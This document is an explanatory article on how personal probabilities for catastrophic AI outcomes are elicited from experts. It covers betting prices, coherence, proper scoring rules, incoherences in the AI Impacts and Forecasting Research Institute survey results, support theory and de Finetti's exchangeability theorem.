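# Eliciting experts' personal probabilities for catastrophic or untestable AI outcomes

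## What is a personal probability, and how is it elicited?

A personal probability is a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen. Elicitation means getting these numbers from people through questions, bets or scores. Safety engineers and insurers have long relied on it when there are too few records to calculate a rate. AI researchers are now asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, an event for which there are no records at all, and their answers are nicknamed p(doom), for "probability of doom".

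These figures reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, printed both posts and called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI supported the warnings and that a senior Pentagon official flatly rejected them.

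Other public estimates vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, listed 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

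### A price for a ticket

One way to elicit a person's probability for an event is to ask her to price a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. After she names a price, an opponent decides whether she must buy or sell the ticket at that price. If she names a price higher or lower than she thinks the ticket is worth, the opponent could make her buy it for too much or sell it too cheaply, so her safest course is to name the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell. If that price is $10, her personal probability for the event is 10%.

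The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built his theory of probability on this device from the late 1920s. Frank Ramsey had reached much the same idea in Cambridge a little earlier, but neither knew of the other's work. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage replaced money bets with preferences between acts. An act here is anything that assigns a consequence to each way the world might turn out. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected value, using a single set of probabilities and a scale of value.

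His approach also suggests a gentler way of asking. The interviewer offers the expert a choice between $100 if the event happens and $100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red, then varies the number of red balls until she has no preference. If that happens at ten red balls, her probability is 10%. Because the prize is the same on both sides, her attitude to risk doesn't affect the answer. The method assumes that $100 is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens, which is a safe assumption for rain but a doubtful one for a catastrophe.

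If we interpret Hubinger's "more than 10%" as a price, it commits him to paying $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the outcome occurs, setting aside how he would collect. It does not specify the price at which he would sell the ticket.

### Frequency and chance

Many people hear a percentage as a frequency, such as the share of flights that crash. We have no such frequency for AI catastrophes. *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains that the frequency view gives no general justification for applying the rules of probability to a single event that cannot recur. Even the idea of a repeatable event is doubtful, because nobody knows all the conditions surrounding each trial.

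Others take a probability to be a chance, a supposed feature of the world that exists whether or not anyone knows it, like the bias of a coin. On this reading Hubinger was estimating a hidden quantity. His estimate could be wrong, and even knowing how the decade ended would not reveal the true value, because history runs only once. De Finetti thought there were no such quantities. He wrote "Probability does not exist" in capitals in the preface to his *Theory of Probability*, and he replaced the unknown chance with a personal judgement about which events are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the person's probabilities.

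In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, and plane-crash odds draw on a century of aviation data, but nobody has measured anything that bears on extinction by AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is 10% to 20%, likewise called such estimates wild guesses and gut feelings in an interview that Scribner cites.

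De Finetti could have accepted most of this objection. On his view, a meteorologist's 30% for rain is also a personal judgement, and meteorologists give similar figures because they share a great deal of evidence. The objection therefore does not show that Hubinger's 10% is meaningless, but it does raise the question of how much weight other people should give to a judgement based on so little evidence, which a definition of probability cannot answer.

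### The sure-loss argument

When a person prices several related tickets, the prices can conflict. Suppose three tickets concern the first global catastrophe before 2100, meaning an event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. To keep the causes exclusive, a judge must attribute the catastrophe either to AI or to something else. The first ticket pays $100 if the cause is AI, the second pays $100 if it is something else, and the third pays $100 whatever the cause.

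An expert prices the tickets at $5, $4 and $6. She regards each price as fair, so she will trade in either direction. An opponent sells her the first two for $9 and buys the third from her for $6, which leaves her $3 down before anything has happened. The payouts never win it back:

| What happens | AI ticket (she holds) | Other-cause ticket (she holds) | Any-cause ticket (she owes) | Net price | Her total |
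|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the catastrophe | +$100 | $0 | −$100 | −$3 | −$3 |
| Something else causes it | $0 | +$100 | −$100 | −$3 | −$3 |
| No catastrophe | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$3 | −$3 |

The first two tickets together pay the same as the third, so she has valued the same thing at $9 and at $6. If she had priced the third at $12, the opponent would have reversed every trade and she would again have lost $3. Given her first two prices, she can avoid a sure loss only by pricing the third at $9. Her prices then follow the addition rule of probability, by which the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Similar trades would guarantee her a loss if she priced a ticket below zero or above $100, or if she priced a ticket that is bound to pay at anything other than $100.

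Prices that leave no opening of this kind are called coherent, and de Finetti proved that they are exactly the prices that obey the rules of probability. The trades above show that prices that break the rules leave such an opening. Conversely, if a person's prices obey the rules, every bet at those prices has an expected gain of zero by her own probabilities, so she cannot lose in every outcome, because losses alone cannot average to zero.

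An expert who refused to bet would still assign two different values to the same payoff. An official who used her answers in a cost-benefit calculation would get a different result depending on which value he chose.

The exclusivity condition matters because, if the tickets covered the whole period and both kinds of catastrophe could happen in it, the first two tickets might both pay while the third paid only once. Prices of $5, $4 and $6 would then be coherent for someone who gave a 3% probability to both happening (5 + 4 − 3 = 6). A questionnaire that is vague about causes can therefore make coherent answers look incoherent, or hide a real inconsistency.

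Coherence also constrains how estimates with different dates and conditions relate to each other. A catastrophe by 2030 is also a catastrophe by 2036, so a coherent forecaster can't give the earlier deadline a higher probability. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's post correctly but then describes it as a 10% chance of destruction by 2030. That description combines Hubinger's number with something like Coxon's date, and the result is a much stronger claim than Hubinger made.

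To elicit a conditional probability, de Finetti used the price of a called-off bet, which is void and the stake returned unless the stated condition holds. In November 2026, Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) asked Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, about the risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity. Christiano put it nearer 10% than 1% over the next year, and at significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them down much. The overall probability must be an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how probable each condition is, so his answers are consistent only if he thinks a slowdown is fairly likely and the risk is lower if one happens. For illustration, if the risk were 20% at full speed and 2% otherwise, an overall risk of 10% would require a probability of about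 44% for full speed.

### Coherence without accuracy

Coherence does not determine which number an expert should choose. One expert may price the ticket on an AI catastrophe at $1 and the ticket against it at $99, while a second prices both at $50. Both experts are coherent. A broker could buy the catastrophe ticket from the first for $1, sell it to the second for $50 and keep $49, but that profit comes from their disagreement and does not show that either is incoherent. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is as coherent as a figure of one in a million, if the rest of his probabilities are consistent with it.

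Judging someone's probabilities requires comparing them with what happens, and the usual first test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if roughly 10% of the events to which she gives 10% occur, roughly 30% of those to which she gives 30%, and so on. The test needs many events, because a single catastrophe, or a decade without one, is compatible with a forecast of 10% and also with a forecast of 40%. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

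### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule assigns each forecast a score once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score.

Some scoring rules give experts a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose the penalty is the distance between q and x, where q is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who believes the probability is p then expects a penalty of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + q(1 − 2p). Whenever p is below one half, this is smallest at q = 0, so an expert who believes the risk of catastrophe is 10% would do best to report no risk.

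The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the distance in 1950. The Brier score is (q − x)², and lower is better. The expected penalty is now:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expert cannot change the last term, which depends only on her belief. The squared term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she does best only by reporting her true belief.

The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster who reports probability q by −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper. The two scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Someone who reports 0% for an event that then occurs receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

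The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters for small probabilities. Suppose an expert is paid $100 minus $100 times her Brier score. If she believes 10% and reports 1%, she expects to lose 81 cents compared with reporting honestly. If she believes 1% and reports 0.1%, she expects to lose less than a cent, although she has again understated her belief tenfold. The expected loss from misreporting is a hundred times smaller in the second case under the Brier score, but only about ten times smaller under the logarithmic score. Both rules also assume that the expert cares about her expected payment. People who dislike risk tend to shade their reports towards 50%, which narrows the gap between the two possible payments.

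De Finetti also used scores to make a second argument for coherence, one that doesn't need an opponent. Suppose the expert who reported 5%, 4% and 6% for the three catastrophe tickets had instead reported 4%, 3% and 7%, which obey the addition rule. The sum of her three Brier penalties would have been 0.0003 lower whether AI caused a catastrophe, something else caused one, or none occurred. For any incoherent set of reports, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome.

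### Why AI outcomes are hard to elicit

Bets and scores work well for rain forecasts because rain is common and everyone, including the forecaster, can see the next day whether it fell. An AI catastrophe has no past cases, so experts have no frequency to start from, and their calibration can't be tested on a run of similar forecasts. People could also argue for years over whether humanity had lost control of its AI systems, and most of the experts who make forecasts about 2100 will die before then.

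Extinction adds a further difficulty, because people can score Hubinger's forecast in 2036 only if AI hasn't killed everyone by then. An expert who foresees this expects a penalty only if humanity survives. If she believes extinction has probability p and reports q, her expected Brier penalty shrinks to (1 − p)q², which she minimizes by reporting zero unless she is certain of extinction.

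## Do researchers' probabilities for AI catastrophe obey the rules of probability?

Coherence is a property of one person's probabilities, so the cleanest way to test it is to ask that person about several related events and see whether the answers conflict. Few experts will answer enough questions for this. Researchers who survey them usually give each wording of a question to a different random group, or publish only a panel's medians (the middle answer to each question when all the answers are ranked).

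An expert whose own probabilities conflict is incoherent. If two randomly assigned groups give conflicting probabilities, no individual has contradicted themselves, but some members probably would have if they had answered both questions. A panel's median probabilities can conflict even if every member is coherent.

### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, wrote in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon", so the latest available results are from 2023. They are now dated, since they show what researchers thought less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

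For that wave, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for the email address of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Their invitations reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) took part, for $50 each. To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random subset of the questions. They also wrote several versions of the important questions to see whether the wording changed the answers.

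Critics suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to reply, which would inflate the figures for extinction. Grace (2025) gave several reasons to doubt this in *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as the whole group.

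These are good reasons to think that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% median, but a much milder difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents could have. On a question that went to everyone, about "extremely bad" outcomes of advanced AI, 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. The team compared public details of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and found that women, industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely to reply, but it could not compare the two groups' opinions.

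Anyone who wants to know what AI researchers in general believe has to settle this dispute. It matters less for testing whether their probabilities are coherent, because the computer assigned the wordings at random after people had decided to take part. A difference between the answers to two wordings therefore can't come from who chose to reply, although it may hold only for the kind of person who does.

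### Contradictions within one person

One part of the survey tested individuals directly by asking them for three pairs of a date and a probability for each of several milestones, such as the day when AI can fold laundry as well as a shop assistant. As with forecasts of catastrophe, the probabilities must not fall as the dates get later. In the journal version of the paper, published under the same title in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that 206 of 2,752 people broke this rule at least once (another passage of the appendix gives 196). In the smaller 2022 wave, 38 of 711 did so.

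Someone who gave AI catastrophe a 40% chance by 2033 and a 30% chance by 2043 would be certain to lose money if she traded bets at those odds. Suppose each ticket pays $100 if the catastrophe happens by its date. An opponent sells her the 2033 ticket for $40 and buys the 2043 ticket from her for $30. She is down $10 and cannot win it back, because whenever her ticket pays, she owes the same amount on the other one.

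Some of these people may have misunderstood the question. A respondent who gives 20%, 50% and 30% for the next ten, 20 and 50 years may be dividing 100% among three separate periods. If so, she believes that the milestone has a 20% probability within ten years, 70% within 20 and 100% within 50, which is coherent. The team found this pattern and discarded further answers from 67 people whose three probabilities added up to exactly 100% and who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. An interviewer could have pointed out the conflict and asked what the person meant, but the survey used an online form.

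The team removed all the falling sequences before calculating the published dates. This was sensible, because no valid probability curve can fit such sequences, but the published curves therefore make the answers look more consistent than they were.

About one in 13 respondents failed this test, which was very easy because the three numbers were next to each other on the screen. Conflicts between questions that are further apart or less obviously related are harder to notice.

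### A narrower cause with a higher probability

Near the end of the survey each person answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The computer chose which one. The questions differed only in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit:

| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
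|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Extinction within 100 years is a special case of extinction at any time, so it can't be more probable. The estimates are consistent with this, since the median is the same for both and the mean is slightly lower for extinction within 100 years.

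In the other comparison, the medians were in the wrong order. Extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause human extinction. There are others, such as a war fought with AI weapons that stay under human control. A coherent person therefore can't give extinction from loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for AI advances overall. The medians were the same in 2022, when different researchers answered the same two questions.

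Comparing medians is a fair test here. If every member of a group gives the narrower event a probability no higher than the broader one, the group's median for the narrower event can't be higher either. This is because at least half the members are at or below the median for the broader event, and their probabilities for the narrower event must also be at or below that figure. If the narrower event has the higher median when two random groups are compared, the cause is therefore incoherence, chance differences between the groups, or people reading the questions differently.

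The doubling exaggerates the difference. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of a group answers 10% or more. Here that share rose only from 47% to 51%. The means give a better idea of the size of the effect, and they differ by a modest 3.2 percentage points. Given how widely the answers were spread, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred random splits, so the effect is probably real.

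Misreading could explain some of it. A hurried respondent might take the second question to be about how likely extinction would be *if* humans had lost control of AI. That conditional probability can easily be higher than the probability that AI causes extinction at all. Nobody saw both questions, so the survey can't show how many people would have given conflicting answers, or whether they would have changed their minds on noticing the conflict.

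This comparison is informative because the split was random. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that asked an audience an adapted version of the first question before the event began. Their median was in the band from 40% to 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years later, and ticked a band, whereas the researchers had typed a number. The organisers had also added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI development. The gap is far larger than the one between 5% and 10%, but it isn't evidence about coherence, because different people can disagree without any of them being incoherent.

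### Dates for every task and for every job

The largest conflict in the AI Impacts surveys is between two estimates of when machines will be able to replace people. One random group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when they would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

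| | 10% probability by | 50% probability by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks (1,714 respondents) | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations (774 respondents) | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it seems that they can do every occupation. The date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task. The respondents put it 69 years later, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

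Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they pointed out that the two sets of questions differed in other ways. The people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all occupations. Some respondents may also doubt that an occupation is nothing more than its tasks. But it is difficult to believe that these differences justify a gap of 69 years.

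A second experiment left less room for such explanations, because both groups answered about the same milestone. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that machines could do every task. The other half gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. If a person's beliefs are coherent, both sets of answers lie on a single curve linking dates with probabilities. The group that gave years reached a 50% probability at 17 years, while the group that gave probabilities reached it at 34.

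Some of that difference may come from the calculation. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement, and that three points near one end of a curve do little to pin down the other end. Still, the group that chose the probabilities also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and AI Impacts gives the two equal weight. Its headline date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups who were asked the same thing and differed by 17 years.

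### Percentages and "1 in X"

Ezra Karger and colleagues found an effect that appears much larger than any of these while running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest about threats to humanity. They also surveyed 912 college graduates with no special knowledge of AI or forecasting. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

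In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the researchers changed the format. They listed ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn eventually becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction by 2100 fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 30 million.

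A ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out by 2100 would be worth $5 at the first median and less than a thousandth of a cent at the second. The graduates learned nothing between the two surveys that could justify such a change, because the frequency of lightning deaths has almost no bearing on human extinction. The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. The new median was close to one of the examples, which suggests that the examples influenced the answers.

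The median for AI stayed at a similar fraction of the median for all causes, 40% in the first survey and 50% in the second, even though both medians fell by a factor of more than 500,000. The graduates seem to have had a rough idea of how AI ranked among the dangers but almost no idea of the overall level of risk, which they took from whatever scale the researchers offered.

Grace thinks AI researchers would not do the same. She argues that someone who means one in a million, but feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. She adds that many researchers answered 10% or more, which they would hardly do if they meant a tiny number, and that those who had thought hardest about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

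Her first argument is weak, because the graduates' median was 5% when they answered in percentages, and it still collapsed when the format changed. The argument about people who have thought more is better, because they have had time to compare AI with other rare dangers and their probabilities have not collapsed. However, worry about AI may have led them to think about it. A simple, direct test would randomly assign AI researchers to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with and without the examples.

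### Why the description changes the answer

In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, a general explanation for many of these results. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events rather than to the events themselves. Two descriptions of the same event can bring different possibilities to mind and so receive different probabilities, although the rules of probability require the two probabilities to be equal.

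Each description A has a degree of support s(A), which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. When a person judges whether A or its alternative B is true, her probability for A is

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory's main assumption is that a description gains support when someone spells out what it includes. If A covers two exclusive possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

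Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. "Natural causes" already included heart disease and cancer, but the longer list made people think of them.

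An AI catastrophe is an obvious candidate for unpacking because the word "catastrophe" covers so many different scenarios. Suppose an expert's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 1 and her support for "AI causes no catastrophe" is 19. Her probability of catastrophe is 1/20, or 5%. An interviewer then mentions loss of control, engineered viruses and automated warfare, which raises her support for catastrophe to 1.5 and her probability to 1.5/20.5, or about 7%. If the interviewer had instead listed ways things could go well (progress stalls, safety methods work, governments step in), her support for "no catastrophe" might have risen to 29, and her probability would have fallen to 1/30, or about 3%. The interviewer can therefore push the figure up or down by choosing which side to describe in detail, even though the expert learns nothing new.

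The AI Impacts data contain a possible example. All respondents first divided 100% among five outcomes of advanced AI, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and on average gave 9% to the worst. The same people later answered one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment alone, and the mean answers were between 14% and 19%. Support theory predicts a difference in this direction, because the first question lists four alternatives to disaster and the later ones list none.

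The evidence is not strong, though. Some people may have counted disempowerment as merely "on balance bad" in the first question, and the medians were mostly 5% for both kinds of question. In 2022 the mean for the worst outcome was 14%, much closer to the later answers. But each respondent answered both kinds of question, and AI Impacts has put the anonymised data online, so a researcher could check whether individuals' own answers conflict.

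Support theory predicts that the probabilities people give for the parts of an event will add up to more than the probability they give for the whole, but it does not by itself explain why the median for loss of control, a single part, was higher than the median for the whole. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented this stronger effect in 1983. They asked one group about a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and another group about an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. The second group gave a higher probability, although every flood that fits the second description also fits the first. A specific cause makes a story easier to imagine, and "human inability to control" AI provides a cause that "future AI advances" leaves unspecified.

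### When every expert is coherent and the medians are not

So far the blame has fallen on the people answering, but the person who summarises their answers can create a conflict too. Suppose three experts price the three tickets from the sure-loss argument, on whether the first global catastrophe before 2100 comes from AI, from another cause or from either:

| | From AI | From another cause | From either |
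|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Expert 2 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Mean | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The medians break the addition rule even though each expert obeys it. An official who used the medians as her own prices would give away the two single-cause tickets and pay $10 for a ticket that pays out on either cause. The payouts would cancel whatever happened, leaving her $10 poorer. The means always add up correctly if each expert's answers do.

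The separate medians can also add up to more than the median for either outcome happening. If the experts' pairs of answers were (10%, 0%), (10%, 10%) and (0%, 10%), the separate medians would both be 10%, which add up to 20%, but the median for either outcome would be 10%. So when a panel's medians fail to add up, we can't conclude that any member was incoherent. But if the same people answered every question and the medians come in the wrong order, at least one member must have been incoherent.

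This gives a way to check the most recent large panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), published the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in short-range forecasting. They estimated the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI, under a scenario of slow progress to 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and under a scenario of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The experts' medians were:

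| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both rows rise with the date, as they must. Under rapid progress the median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which is higher than the 10% for AI, so the order across causes is right as well. (Whether the difference between the rows measures the effect of faster progress is a separate matter.)

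Passing this test is only mild evidence of coherence, because medians can hide many individual mistakes. Suppose three panellists give probabilities for 2050 and 2100 of 5% and 4%, 6% and 20%, and 8% and 7%. Two of the three have given the later date a lower probability, yet the median rises from 6% to 7%.

Subtracting 10% from 15% also doesn't show that the experts put the risk from everything except AI at 5%, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. The institute avoided a similar mistake when it estimated AI's share of the total risk. It divided each expert's figure for AI by the same expert's figure for any cause, then took the median of these ratios, which was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. A ratio above 100% would mean that an expert's probabilities were incoherent, but readers can't tell from the median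 whether any expert's ratio was that high.

In their written explanations, some experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats as substantial risks in their own right. This disagreement creates another difficulty, because two experts with the same expectations about the future might give different probabilities for an AI catastrophe if they attribute the same war to different causes.

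### Twenty-four separate risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) divided the danger much more finely, into 24 risks. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 participants judged the risks over the next five years. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Among the five most severe risks, the highest probability was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. All 24 risks stayed above 5% even if society took practical precautions.

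Eighteen risks at 10% or more add up to at least 180%. The total can exceed 100% without breaking the rules of probability because the risks can happen together and the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs both under dangerous capabilities and under weapons and cyberattacks.

The figures are therefore consistent with a wide range of total risks. If the risks were all aspects of the same few disasters, the probability of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%. If 18 risks of exactly 10% were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Unpacking may have inflated the separate figures, since each expert read a description of every risk before judging it. Researchers could measure the inflation by asking a random half of the experts the single question "any catastrophic harm from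 AI?" before they saw the list, and the other half afterwards.

The two sets of experts judged very different events, so the gap between these results and the ninth wave's 1% for a catastrophe by 2030 under rapid progress does not show that the experts disagree wildly. The ninth wave defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the people alive, which is over 800 million. In the Delphi study, a risk qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world, so a single cyberattack could qualify on cost alone.

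Another question in the ninth wave concerned an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a median probability of 62% to such an event by 2050, and a median of 25% to it happening by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives about 16% for an event by 2031, although a product of medians is only a rough guide. This is much closer to the Delphi figures, but the Delphi experts gave a probability above 16% to dangerous capabilities alone, with a far higher threshold for deaths.

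Even this remaining gap need not be a disagreement, because the Delphi figures are means, and a few very high probabilities can pull a mean far above the typical answer. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, a risk with a mean of 10% would have a median of about 3%.

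## What does de Finetti put in place of an unknown chance?

An expert may say that the true risk of an AI catastrophe is either 3% or 33%, and that she doesn't know which. This is puzzling if a probability is a person's own degree of belief, because a belief of 3% has to belong to somebody, and she would know it if it were hers. In *Unknown Quantum States*, Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001) therefore call an "unknown probability" an oxymoron. They offer two solutions to a similar puzzle in quantum physics, and both apply here. The expert can name another person whose belief she is trying to guess, or she can express her opinion without mentioning an unknown probability.

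Naming another person rarely helps, because nobody has the right figure. But statisticians can't drop the phrase "unknown probability," because they calculate with unknown probabilities every day. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a trial of the steroid dexamethasone on more than 6,000 people in hospital with COVID-19. The standard analysis assumes that all patients in a group have the same underlying probability of surviving for 28 days. Spiegelhalter considers that assumption false, yet the trial changed medical practice and saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

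De Finetti therefore had to explain why calculations with unknown chances work so well if no such chances exist. He did so in the early 1930s with the idea of exchangeable events.

### Events whose order makes no difference

Suppose an engineer is about to test three valves from the same batch, one after another. Each valve either fails (1) or holds (0), so there are eight possible sequences. These are her probabilities:

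| Failures | Sequences | Probability of each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 60.7% |
| One | 100, 010, 001 | 8.8% |
| Two | 110, 101, 011 | 3.7% |
| Three | 111 | 1.8% |

Her probability for a sequence depends only on how many valves fail, not on which ones. This is what it means for the three events to be exchangeable. She therefore gives every valve the same probability of failing. The probabilities of the sequences in which the first valve fails (100, 110, 101 and 111) add up to 18%, and the total is the same for each of the other two valves.

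Exchangeable events need not be independent. If the engineer thought the valves failed independently, she would give three failures a probability of 0.18³, or about 0.6%. She gives them 1.8%, because one failure would make her suspect the whole batch.

Exchangeability describes her opinion, and a colleague could reasonably disagree. If he thinks the test rig gets hotter with each test, he will find 001 more probable than 100.

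### The representation theorem

Now suppose the engineer would treat any number of further valves in the same way, however long the series. De Finetti proved that there is then exactly one distribution F, over numbers θ between 0 and 1, that reproduces all her probabilities. For any particular sequence with k failures in n tests, her probability is

P = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ).

θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability the sequence would have if each valve independently had a chance θ of failing. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of θ, weighted by F, which statisticians therefore call the mixing distribution.

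The engineer's table comes from a very simple F, with half the weight on θ = 3% and half on θ = 33%. Her probability for the sequence 110, for example, is

½ × (0.03² × 0.97) + ½ × (0.33² × 0.67) = 3.7%.

Conversely, any average of this kind gives exchangeable probabilities, because the formula depends on the number of failures and not on their order.

The engineer said only that the valves' order made no difference to her, not that they had a chance of failing. This still commits her to the same calculations as someone who believes the valves have a fixed chance of failing, either 3% or 33%, but doesn't know which. Caves and colleagues compare a person in her position to someone who imagines a man hidden in a box, setting up every trial in the same way, and who can calculate as if he were there without believing that he is.

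### Why the theorem holds

The proof, which McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023) sets out in full, relies on drawing balls from an urn.

Imagine a very long series of N valves, of which s will fail. Because the engineer considers the valves exchangeable, once she knows s she must regard every arrangement of the s failures as equally probable. The first n valves are then like n balls that someone draws, without putting any back, from an urn with s red balls and N − s black ones. The probability of a particular sequence with k reds is

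[s(s − 1)…(s − k + 1)] × [(N − s)(N − s − 1)…(N − s − n + k + 1)] / [N(N − 1)…(N − n + 1)].

She doesn't know s, so her probability for the sequence is the average of this expression over the possible values of s, weighted by her probability for each value.

Drawing a few balls from a very large urn hardly changes the proportion of reds. If an urn holds ten balls and three are red, the probability of drawing two reds in a row is 3/10 × 2/9, or 6.7%. With 300 reds in 1,000 balls, it is 8.98%, and it approaches 0.3², or 9%, as the urn grows with the same proportion of reds. In general, the expression approaches θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where θ is the proportion of reds, s/N.

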